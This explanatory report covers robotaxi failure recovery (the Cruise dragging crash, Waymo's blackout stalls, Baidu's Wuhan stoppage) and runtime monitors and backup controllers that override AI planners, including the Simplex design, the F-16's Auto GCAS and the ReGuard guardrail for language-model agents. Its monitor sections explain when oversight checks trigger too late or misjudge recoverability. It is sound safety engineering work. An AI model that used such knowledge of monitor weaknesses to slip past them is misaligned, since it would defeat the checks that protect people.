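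Uber removed the pause when it resumed testing in December 2018. The new software braked even if it could only make a crash less severe, and it let braking build up four times as fast. It kept an object's history when the classification changed and took into account that pedestrians might cross anywhere. Engineers changed the frequency of Uber's radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and they worked out which system had priority. Uber also put a second person back in the car and added a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

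In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. The company also reported no increase in false alarms. However, it was then testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h) on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, where there was less need for a pause.

### How Cruise's car came to move again

The most detailed account of the Cruise crash is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with an engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent, which Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator. Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and its owner GM, as Smith (2024) points out, and large parts of Exponent's analysis are blacked out. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from the two documents. The main events on 2 October 2023 were these:

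| Time from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits a pedestrian at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.5 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer, at 31 km/h |
| 0 s | It hits her at 30 km/h and registers a side collision |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
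| 1.83 s | It sets off again to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote assistants connect to the car, which is still moving |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest |

Between the two stops, the car dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. It had no passengers. The Nissan's driver fled.

Cruise's software had a subsystem that chose what the car did after a collision. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car would often pull over out of traffic and would otherwise stop and stay there. The choice depended on what the car had hit, where the impact was, and how severe the collision seemed. Pulling over is usually sensible after clipping another vehicle because it reduces the risk of a second crash, but it is disastrous when a person is under the car.

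The software treated any object as a possible pedestrian unless it was large or a motor vehicle, so the crucial mistake was about where the impact occurred. The software misjudged the pedestrian's position, partly because the car's own body hid her from the lidar, and so classified a frontal collision as a side collision. That triggered a manoeuvre called an outermost lane stop instead of an emergency stop.

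The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, which met the manoeuvre's location requirement. But a second error, in the map, put the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so the software started a search for another place to stop. According to Exponent, the false detection of a side collision was the root cause of the movement, and the map error contributed to it. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite the false detection.

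As the woman's body resisted the car, one rear wheel turned by a different amount from the others. This triggered a check unrelated to detecting people, and the software entered a "degraded state" intended for malfunctions, which ended the movement. On Mars, a similar check stops a rover before it digs itself in if its wheel movement doesn't match its progress. The car's check may have prevented a much longer drag, since the car could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres). The car still took three seconds to stop, and Koopman says the relevant degraded state called for gradual slowing, although the report describes an immediate stop.

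### The case for staying put after a crash

The car stopped for a twentieth of a second before moving again. Remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, so a ten-second wait would have given them time to see the video and keep the car stopped. One assistant later recalled seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV" and hearing the bumps.

Koopman argues that such a wait is justified after any detected collision, even if it holds up traffic. He also says a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who may be underneath it. One of Cruise's cameras showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. When a robot has just hit someone, its failure to detect a person is weak evidence that nobody is there.

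Stranded Cruise cars had blocked streets and emergency vehicles in San Francisco, and the city had complained. Koopman suggests that this pressure may have encouraged engineers to design the cars to get out of the way quickly. Staying put can also be dangerous, for example on a level crossing or just beyond a bend on a fast road. Those cases need their own rule, which shouldn't apply to a downtown street with a 25 mph speed limit.

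The crash also shows why the term "minimal risk condition" can mislead. Koopman points out that reaching one doesn't guarantee the lowest possible risk. The Cruise car had already stopped, then moved again to look for a better place to stop. Its software was designed around the risk from other traffic and couldn't detect the much greater risk it would create by moving.

Recovery also depends on people. A bystander called the emergency services two minutes after the crash, and Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors called them. Responders arrived after about eight minutes and had to use the car's communication system to ask the remote assistants to keep the car in place while they freed the woman. Cruise had a written plan for serious incidents, but staff abandoned it that night because, one interviewee said, it was "too manually intensive".

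Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian if it had started braking when she landed in its lane, but also that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. Koopman places more weight on the 2.9 seconds after the Nissan struck her, when she was in obvious danger a few feet from the car. This disagreement matters less for recovery, because Exponent itself judged that an attentive driver who had hit something would have investigated before driving on.

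### What the recall repaired

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision software in 950 driving systems. It said that a car with the update would have remained stationary in the October crash. Cruise did not publish the new rule, so outsiders can't tell whether the rule corrected only this misjudgement or made the car wait after any collision that might involve a person. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) lists the cause as "NR", for "not reported".

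Cruise installed the update on its supervised test cars and promised to do the same before any car drove again without a person on board. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before driverless service resumed.

Cruise estimated that its software could cause a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If all 950 systems, which ran software with the same fault, had driven 100 miles a day, there would have been one such collision every three and a half months to three years. Yet the driverless fleet kept operating until 24 October in California and 26 October elsewhere, while Cruise's chief executive described the crash as an extremely rare event. Koopman recommends suspending operations after a major accident. The case for this is stronger for a fleet than for human drivers, because one driver's mistake doesn't mean that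 949 others would make it in the same situation.

### Waymo's cars at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. It began at about 1:09 p.m., according to ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025), and at one point affected 130,000 customers. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

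Waymo's cars are programmed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's account of a Saturday when traffic lights failed, explains that a car may also ask a person to confirm that its choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some of the delays added to the congestion.

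Waymo introduced the confirmation as a precaution during its early deployment, and it had worked during smaller power cuts. Waiting a few seconds for a person to confirm is a good fallback for one car at one broken traffic light. But there was no fleet-wide requirement for what the cars should do when the people they are asking can't keep up.

As the power cut continued and officials asked residents to stay off the roads, Waymo paused its service. It told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Afterwards it began updating the software to give cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross junctions "more decisively" when the traffic lights were out. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and its training for police and firefighters.

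### How ten helpers fall behind

Waymo's account doesn't include the number of stalled cars or the number of people answering requests, so the figures below are invented. Suppose a company has 800 cars on the road and ten remote helpers. Each request takes half a minute, so the helpers can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day, each car asks for help once every two hours. That produces fewer than seven requests a minute, so cars rarely have to wait.

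Then the traffic lights fail, and every moving car needs help once every ten minutes. The fleet sends 80 requests a minute, four times what the helpers can answer. Requests queue up, and a car that asks for help 40 seconds after the failure will wait two minutes for an answer. After ten minutes, about 380 cars are standing still.

Waiting cars don't send new requests, so the queue eventually stops growing. It settles when only 200 cars are still moving, because they send 20 requests a minute, which matches the rate of 20 answers a minute. The other 600 are stopped in the street, and each waits half an hour for a decision that takes 30 seconds.

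| Change | Cars standing | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 30 minutes |
| 20 helpers instead of 10 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 15 seconds per request instead of 30 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| A request every 20 minutes instead of every 10 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| A request every hour | Almost none | Seconds |

Doubling the staff still leaves half the fleet stuck. The company would need about 40 helpers to keep up, and it could hardly find another 30 trained people on a Saturday afternoon before the streets filled up. Reducing the number of requests works better, which supports Waymo's choice of repair, but it means that cars make more decisions without a person confirming them. More than 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can do this, but Waymo doesn't say how many of those crossings a person had confirmed.

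The calculation also assumes that every request is equally urgent and that answering one frees one car. Pictures from San Francisco showed some robotaxis blocking others, and Stanford CIS notes that helpers might have to free particular cars first. A helper who sees each car separately could tell the third car in a line to go when only the first can move.

The company therefore has to stop sending out cars early, and preferably automatically. In this example, if it waited ten minutes to see whether the lights came back, almost half its fleet would already be stopped in traffic. The length of the queue would be a better trigger. Once the expected wait exceeded two minutes, the company could stop accepting new trips, and cars without passengers could pull over before the next dark junction. The helpers would then only need to assist cars with passengers.

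### The night Baidu's cars stopped in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads across Wuhan, China. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a video cited by a Reuters story on GDN Online, a traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected. Other Chinese reporting puts the number at 80 to 100.

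Some cars stood in the middle lane of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. Stopping there may have been their emergency protocol. According to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their minimal-risk strategy and made them stop where they were. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026), however, says they froze without activating any emergency protocol.

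Neither explanation is official. The police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", and Baidu had not published the cause or its repairs by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Without those details, it isn't clear whether the cars could have pulled over. If only the cloud link had failed, their cameras and lidar should still have worked, and stopping in a live lane was a poor choice. If the fault had also affected the software that steers the car, stopping may have been the best they could do.

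The police said that no one was injured and that passengers had left the cars safely. However, Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* describes passengers stranded for hours and videos of cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. The doors could open, but some passengers didn't want to step out into heavy traffic. Stopping on an elevated ring road is therefore a poor safe state, even if the doors are unlocked.

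The help arrangements failed as well. One passenger's screen displayed a message that staff would arrive within about five minutes, but nobody had come after ten. He reached customer service through the SOS button and got out. Another passenger's emergency calls from the car repeatedly cut off, and he had to ring customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

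Sending people to the cars takes far longer than answering a question remotely. If 20 crews each needed half an hour to reach and move a car, they would take two and a half hours to clear 100 cars, and the average wait would be an hour and a half, even though half an hour is a respectable response time for a single breakdown. These numbers are also illustrative, but one passenger in Wuhan reportedly waited almost two hours on an elevated road before traffic police got him out.

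Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan the next day. The government then stopped issuing new permits for cars at this level of automation and told local authorities to strengthen their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). It allowed permits again in July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026). In early August, Baidu's cars returned to three outlying districts of Wuhan. Starting on quieter roads limits the harm from another mass stop but doesn't fix what caused the first one.

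### One cause, many cars

Engineers usually estimate how many rescue crews they need by assuming that cars get into trouble independently. If each of 500 cars needs rescuing once in 1,000 hours, a call comes in every two hours on average, and two crews can easily cope. But if the cars all fail from a shared cause, all 500 calls may come in the same minute, and the average is useless for planning.

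The shared cause can be inside the fleet, such as Cruise's collision software or a cloud platform that every car depends on, or outside it, as in San Francisco. Testing one car more thoroughly can reveal a software fault but not a shortage of helpers, because in a shortage each car still does what its designers intended.

An event that stops many robots at once can also disable the means of recovering them. The power cut in San Francisco affected mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). More cars needed to ask for help just as it became harder to reach anyone. Axios warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could get in the way of emergency services in an earthquake or a flood. Similarly, if a warehouse's robots all stop when they lose the network, and staff need that network to release them, nobody can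 clear the aisles.

The lesson from Cruise is that a car should wait for a person to look at the scene after a collision, but during a power cut or a network failure that wait may be very long. Designers should therefore define, for each trigger, what the car does if nobody replies. A car that may have hit someone should stay where it is, call the emergency services and go to the front of the helpers' queue. A car that has only lost its connection, and whose sensors still work, should move to the side of the road. If a car can't tell whether it has hit someone, staying put is probably the better default on a slow city street.

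### What the rules require

Most rules on the minimal risk condition deal with a single car that has to end its trip. SAE J3016 defines the terms, but Koopman notes that it excludes safety from its scope. An engineer therefore can't use it to judge whether a particular stopping place is safe enough.

In 2017, six years before the Cruise accident, US federal guidance treated the two problems separately. Its 12 safety elements included fallback to a minimal risk condition and the system's behaviour after a crash, according to the NTSB. But the guidance was voluntary and gave developers few details. They could submit a self-assessment, which the regulator didn't have to approve.

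UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in 2020, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It doesn't prescribe a particular stopping manoeuvre or a maximum number of stalled cars. The safety case could cover movement after a crash and the loss of remote help across a fleet, and an assessor could ask for both. How well this works depends on whether somebody thinks of those situations. Staff at Cruise used the phrase "insane hypothetical" to dismiss the idea that their car should have tracked this pedestrian's movements. This suggests that a safety case based on what developers consider reasonable can leave out a dangerous situation that later occurs.

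UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². The regulation was written for cars with someone in the driver's seat, so it doesn't fit a robotaxi with no one there.

For driverless vehicles, the UN's forum for vehicle rules planned to adopt a broader regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026. The plan combines a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and monitoring of vehicles in use. UN regulations take at least six months to come into force after adoption, so no car in these four incidents had to comply with the new one. The United States and China don't belong to the 1958 agreement under which countries apply such regulations.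 Monitoring vehicles in use could help with fleet-wide failures, because a regulator would see incidents that a test of one car can't produce.

China's draft mandatory standard most directly addresses the failure reported in Wuhan. 凤凰网科技 reports that the text, completed on 16 June 2026, requires an automated driving system to rely on its onboard equipment when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, and not simply pass the problem to remote staff. That would rule out a design in which a working car stops in a traffic lane because it has lost its cloud connection. But much depends on what counts as a "reasonable" control strategy under the standard, and Baidu could argue that stopping in the lane is one.

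Unlike a requirement for one car, a requirement for a fleet would have to state how many cars may stand in traffic lanes at the same time, how long each may stay there, and how many people must be available to move them. It should also apply when the network is down, because a company that can meet those limits only while its cars are connected isn't prepared for an outage.

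## Backup controllers that take over from an AI planner

A backup controller is a simple program, checked beforehand by engineers, that takes over when the AI planner's next action would leave the robot with no safe action to take afterwards. Until then, the planner can drive, grasp or carry without interference. The stalled robotaxis in San Francisco had to wait for a person to confirm what to do next, and a backup controller makes that kind of decision on board.

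### The Simplex design

Lui Sha described this arrangement in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Sha's Simplex architecture switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one (Crenshaw, 2008). The system gains the features of the first and keeps the safety of the second.

Sorting a list is a simple example. Suppose a computer sorts the list with a fast program that nobody has verified. A few lines of code can check whether the output is complete and in order. If it isn't, the computer discards it and runs a slow method that mathematicians have proved correct, so the final list is right even when the fast program fails.

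A robot can't discard a movement it has already made, so it has to check each action beforehand, including where the action would leave it.

A vote among several different AI planners would not replace a backup controller, because the planners might all overlook the same glass door. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a slide summary of Sha's paper, Foo attributes the gain in reliability to a simple, reliable core rather than to the degree of diversity.

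*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the term run time assurance for the wider family of such methods. The Simplex system it describes has a primary controller, a backup controller, a monitor that watches for danger, and logic that decides which controller's commands reach the motors. The primary controller can be a neural network or a human, because the monitor doesn't depend on how it works. Engineers therefore don't have to repeat the safety proof whenever someone updates the AI planner. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

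### Which actions the switch allows

A car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 mph hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to distinguish states that are acceptable now from states that will stay acceptable. A monitor that checks only whether the current state is acceptable would switch to the backup too late.

The rule needs three definitions. The state *s* covers whatever matters for safety, such as the robot's position, its speed and what it is holding. *F*(*s*, *a*) is the set of all states the robot might be in after taking action *a*, allowing for errors such as slipping wheels. *R* is the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the backup can keep the robot out of failure and bring it to a safe state. The monitor then allows action *a* in state *s* only if

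*F*(*s*, *a*) ⊆ *R*

The planner's action is carried out only if the backup controller would still work from every state that could come next. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

The rule protects the robot however bad the planner's proposals are. The robot starts in *R*, and any action the monitor allows keeps it in *R*, so the backup still works when the monitor rejects an action. This holds only if *F* and *R* are correct, and the main objections to the method concern whether they are.

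*R* depends on the backup, because the same position and speed can be recoverable with one backup and not with another. Suppose a robot is moving at 2 m/s, one metre from a shelf. A backup that brakes at 4 m/s² stops it in half a metre, if braking starts at once. If the robot is carrying the pan of boiling water, a backup that avoids spilling it can brake at only 1.2 m/s² and needs almost 1.7 metres, which is more than the robot has.

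Someone therefore has to choose a specific backup in advance, rather than leave the robot to improvise one, because *R* can't be computed without it and the monitor needs *R* before it can test the plan's first action. The robot may lift the pan only if the backup already has a free heatproof surface to put it on. Otherwise the pan should stay on the hob.

An AI model can still help with recovery. Hobbs and colleagues describe backup controllers, which can be neural networks, that propose new escape routes while the machine is running. A monitor simulates each route and stores it only if it is safe, so the machine never relies on an unchecked one. If the model later finds no better route, the machine follows the last one stored.

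The escape route has to end somewhere the machine can stay safely. A ground vehicle can stop, but an aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air, so its backup controller may steer it into a circle that it can fly repeatedly without hitting anything.

Designers also have to decide when to return control to the planner. If the backup returns it as soon as the danger passes, the robot may switch rapidly between the two controllers, which can wear out its actuators. A latched design keeps the backup in control until the robot meets a separate release condition. The MQ-9 that stalled after its link returned needed such a condition.

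### What a second of thinking costs

With speed *v*, delay *t* before braking and braking rate *b*, a robot's stopping distance is

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*b*)

At 2 m/s with braking of 4 m/s², the second term is always 0.5 metres. The delay makes the difference:

| Delay before braking | Distance needed at 2 m/s | Fastest speed with 0.9 m of clear floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s (a stored response) | 0.9 m | 2 m/s |
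| 1 s (a model thinks of a response) | 2.5 m | 0.8 m/s |
| 5 s (a slower model) | 10.5 m | 0.2 m/s |

If a robot waits one second for a model to generate a response, its stopping distance nearly triples. To stop in the same space as a robot with a stored response, it would have to drive at less than half the speed.

For example, suppose the monitor applies this rule with the stored response when the robot is 1.15 metres from a shelf and moving at 2 m/s. The planner's next command is to continue at that speed for another 0.1 seconds. That would leave 0.95 metres, and the backup needs 0.9 metres to stop the robot, so the monitor allows it. The following command would leave only 0.75 metres, so the monitor rejects it and the backup stops the robot 5 cm from the shelf.

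Faster models will shorten the delay, and a model that answered in 0.2 seconds would need no more space than the stored response. But someone would still have to know, before the robot moved, that the model's answer would work. Planning can take as long as necessary while the robot is standing somewhere safe.

### How the F-16 avoids the ground

The F-16 fighter has a backup controller with a long service record, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn above Arizona, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet (5,200 metres) to less than 8,000 feet in under ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, shouted over the radio three times for him to recover. Auto GCAS took over at the third call. Hobbs and colleagues report that it recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

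The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began its recovery now, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the recovery starts as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The aircraft rolls upright abruptly and pulls up at about 5 *g* until it is clear of the ground. The pilot can end the manoeuvre at any time. The system follows the recoverable-set rule with a human as the primary controller, since the pilot may fly anywhere from which the roll and pull would still work.

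The F-16 version has only this one manoeuvre. A single manoeuvre is easier to verify and takes less computing than working out the best escape for each dive. The manoeuvre also resembles what pilots learn to do themselves, which helped them trust it. Versions for less agile aircraft may choose from three or more manoeuvres.

The designers worked hard to prevent needless activations. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists the system's three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. One reason to put preventing collisions last is that pilots can switch the system off, and one told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead them to do so.

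To find out how late the system could activate, pilots in a 1995 study dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. The designers used the results to set a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An activation counts as nuisance-free if waiting another 1.5 seconds would have been too late. The system also stays off during landing and aerial refuelling, and pilots can choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying.

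The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system also stays off if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a wrong reading of which way is up could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. With the system off, the pilot is still in charge, but a robot would be left with the AI planner in charge and no backup. The robot should therefore stop, while it is still able to, if it loses the monitor.

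Shapiro reports that flight tests produced 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those tests were independent and typical of real use, the failure rate is below about 0.2% with 95% confidence.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in *Auto GCAS*. Neither count is dated, and the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) gives no newer one, so the true number may be higher. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy plans to fit the system to its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

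These results are strong evidence that a backup can rescue a machine from a controller nobody has verified. But the F-16 has advantages that a household robot lacks. The ground doesn't move, the air force has a map of it, and there is usually empty air above the aircraft. A second hazard makes the task harder, as it did for Amazon's drone between the cart and the other drone. Engineers have therefore combined Auto GCAS with a system for avoiding other aircraft, so that a maneuver to avoid a mid-air collision doesn't fly the aircraft into the ground.

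### A guardrail that steers instead of refusing

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, a 2026 conference paper for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), Pandya, Bland and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models that act on a user's behalf. Most guardrails for these models block outputs that look harmful. Blocking works when a user requests bomb-making instructions, but a model that refuses to steer a car heading for an obstacle may cause the crash.

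Their formulation starts with a margin *ℓ*(*s*), the distance to failure. For a car, this is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and for a shopping assistant it is the money left in the budget. A negative margin means failure. The value of the agent's situation *z*, as encoded from its recent observations and actions, is

*V*(*z*) = max over policies ( min over time *ℓ*(*s*) )

*V* measures how close the agent will come to failure if it does its best to avoid it. If *V* is negative, failure is unavoidable. *Q*(*z*, *a*) measures the same thing for an agent that takes action *a* first and then does its best to avoid failure. The guardrail lets an action through if its *Q* is positive and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest *Q*.

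In Simplex, engineers choose a backup and compute its recoverable set. The ReGuard guardrail is a language model with one billion parameters that learns both the monitor and the recovery policy through reinforcement learning on simulated outcomes. It is not a simple, checked controller, and nobody has proved that its recoveries work.

In the main test, a language model steered a simulated car between obstacles using a written description of the scene. The car moved at constant speed, so it couldn't stop. The first comparison let each guardrail do all the steering:

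| Guardrail | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on another model's one-step safety scores | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o had no special training for the task, and newer models might do better. The test shows that recovery can work better than refusal, but because the car had no way to stop, it doesn't show how often it would for robots that can stop.

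Pandya and colleagues also used guardrails as shields that stepped in only when they detected danger. One baseline, modelled on the existing guardrail LlamaGuard, stopped the simulation when it predicted that the car's next action would cause an immediate failure. It had the lowest failure rate because it ended runs before the crash, but it didn't help the car reach the goal more often. Adding a separately trained recovery policy barely helped, even though that policy steered well when it had control throughout, because the monitor raised the alarm too late for it to recover. The recoverable-set rule requires a monitor to trigger while the backup it calls on can still recover.

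The second setting was a shopping site, where the agent could remove up to five items to bring a cart under $50. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, the same as GPT-4o. In the third, the guardrail advised a simulated human driver. As a shield, it raised the success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%, or from 26.4% to 41.6% when the driver listened only to urgent advice. The researchers gave it the correct steering direction, so the result measures how well it persuaded the driver more than how well it judged what to do.

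ReGuard's main weakness was overconfidence in its recovery policy. Of the driving actions from which that policy would fail, ReGuard classified 44% as recoverable, which can make the backup start too late to help.

### Backups for robots that run on learned policies

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) tested a learned backup controller on a real Franka robot arm. The arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any.

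They first used 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which the arm spilled sweets, to train a world model, a neural network that predicts how an action will change the scene. People labelled the images that showed a spill. A second stage of training was then used to estimate which earlier states made a spill unavoidable and which actions best prevented one. During use, the filter predicted the result of each proposed action 15 times a second and took over if that result was too close to a state that made a spill unavoidable.

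One of the arm's control policies had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it grabbed the closed end and lifted, tipping the contents towards the opening. The filter cut the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, which works out to a drop from about 11 of 15 runs to 4. In all but one of the remaining spills, the bag lost less than 5% of its contents. A well-trained policy spilled only one Skittle in 15 runs, with or without the filter, so the filter didn't hinder it.

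With so few runs, the true spill rate with the filter could be anywhere from about 8% to 55%. Spilling that often may be acceptable with sweets but not with boiling water.

Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, tested a backup for VLAs in simulation. Its monitor copied the exact state of the simulator and tried the VLA's next half-second of movement in the copy. If the movement broke a safety limit, for example by pushing another object more than 5 mm, the monitor tried 15 alternatives from the same VLA. If those all failed, it tried two prepared movements, which lifted the arm either straight up or away from the nearest object.

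On one set of tasks, the share of runs without a violation rose from 70.5% to 94%, while task success fell from 88% to 83%. Using only the two simple prepared movements came within 3.5 percentage points of the full safety gain on that set and within one point on another. Choosing only among the VLA's alternatives fell short of the full gain by 9.5 and 5.8 points. This is good evidence for preparing a recovery in advance.

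However, the check took 5 to 8 seconds when it predicted danger, while the robot carries out each decision in a quarter of a second. The simulator could pause during the check, but a real arm would need another backup to hold it safely until the monitor finished.

### When the model or the sensors are wrong

The rule protects a robot only if it predicts the next state correctly. Suppose a robot moving at 2 m/s needs at least 0.9 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s² as expected, and the backup takes over when the sensor puts a shelf exactly that far away. If the floor is wet and the robot brakes at only 2 m/s², it hits the shelf at 1.4 m/s. If the floor is dry but the sensor overestimates the distance by 10 cm, it hits the shelf at 0.9 m/s.

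Handling objects can require much greater accuracy. When Bolla added errors to the object positions that the monitor used, a typical error of about 3 mm removed 70% of the safety gain on one set of tasks and 34% on another. Cameras may also produce a few large errors that don't show up in an average. A camera-based estimator with a typical error of 0.56 mm removed more of the gain than random errors of about the same size did.

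Learned world models can also hallucinate in situations their training data covers poorly, as *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) points out. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) adds that a filter can't use information missing from the model's compressed picture of the scene. If that picture doesn't record whether a pot has its lid on, the filter has to treat both cases alike.

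Failure predictors for vision-language-action models estimate whether a task is going wrong, but they don't solve this problem. Bolla trained six models to predict violations. They were fairly good at recognising dangerous situations but little better than chance at picking the safest of several actions in those situations.

### Too cautious to be useful

Designers can allow for errors by including them in *F*, the set of possible next states. To cover both the wet floor and the 10 cm error, the robot has to keep 1.5 metres free instead of 0.9. If it has only 0.9 metres, it must slow from 2 m/s to 1.4. These limits are tolerable, but each added uncertainty shrinks the set of allowed actions, and enough of them may leave the robot unable to do its job.

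Nakamura and colleagues tested safety filters in a simulated task in which a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. When they tightened the threshold on an alternative filter, the share of runs with a toppled block fell from 28% to 22%, but the share in which the robot failed to finish rose from 4% to 70%. With their own filter, the shares were 20% and zero, so making a robot safer doesn't always make it less able to finish its task. Poor data can also make a filter too cautious. When they trained a world model for a simulated car only on left turns and straight driving, the filter treated failure as unavoidable in any situation that called for a right turn.

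Interventions can also affect the planner. A vision-language-action model (VLA) learns from demonstrations, and a filter's correction may put the arm in a position that none of them covered. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) proposes training on more varied demonstrations so that the VLA can continue from such positions. Robot makers could also follow the F-16's approach and measure how late a backup can step in before people feel unsafe, instead of adding margins until complaints stop.

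### Defining failure in a kitchen

For the F-16, failure means hitting the ground. For a kitchen robot, it might mean spilling water, scratching a table, leaving a hot pan within a toddler's reach, or recycling a letter that someone wanted to keep. Nobody has a complete list of these failures, so the recoverable set can't be computed.

Learning from examples removes the need to write a definition of the failure. Nobody had to describe a Skittles spill mathematically, because people could recognise one in a picture. But the method needs examples of the failure. Spilling and recording 150 bags of sweets is easy, but the same approach can't be used to collect examples of injuries such as a child being scalded.

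A learned definition is also hard to change. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) notes that a new safety requirement typically means redesigning or retraining the filter. It explores filters that accept requirements in ordinary language, and tests how well eleven vision-language models judge whether a robot has failed. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify what to avoid by supplying an image. Either method would let a household add its own rules, but a rule like "don't throw away anything important" is hard to show in an image, and stating it in words still leaves the robot to work out what is important.

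A backup controller can guard against many of the worst physical accidents because they involve things engineers can measure, such as speed, tilt, grip and distance from people. The objection still holds for household tasks as a whole, since it may be impossible to define a well-kept kitchen. For example, a backup could keep the robot from spilling boiling water, but not from pouring it away when someone wanted it for tea.

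## Rolling back robot arms run by vision-language-action models

A backup controller has to act before a failure, and someone must have defined that failure in advance. Many of a robot arm's mistakes are smaller and have already happened by the time anyone could react, such as closing the gripper beside the handle or dropping a block halfway to the box. The arm could then go back to where it was before the mistake and try again. In 2026 several groups tested this idea on arms run by vision-language-action models (VLAs). Most of them returned only the arm to an earlier position, which is much easier than returning the things it has touched.

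### How Backtrack retraces the arm's path

VLAs learn mainly from recordings of successful demonstrations, so their training includes few examples of what to do after a mistake. More time doesn't help them much. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) found that doubling the time limit on a set of long simulated tasks raised the success rates of three VLAs by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points.

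The Backtrack method lets the VLA start again from a position that its training is more likely to have covered. It adds a small neural network that predicts failure, without retraining the VLA. To choose its next movements, the VLA already computes an internal summary of the camera images and the instruction. The predictor uses this summary to estimate the probability that the current attempt at the task will fail. The predictor adds less than 1% to the size of the model.

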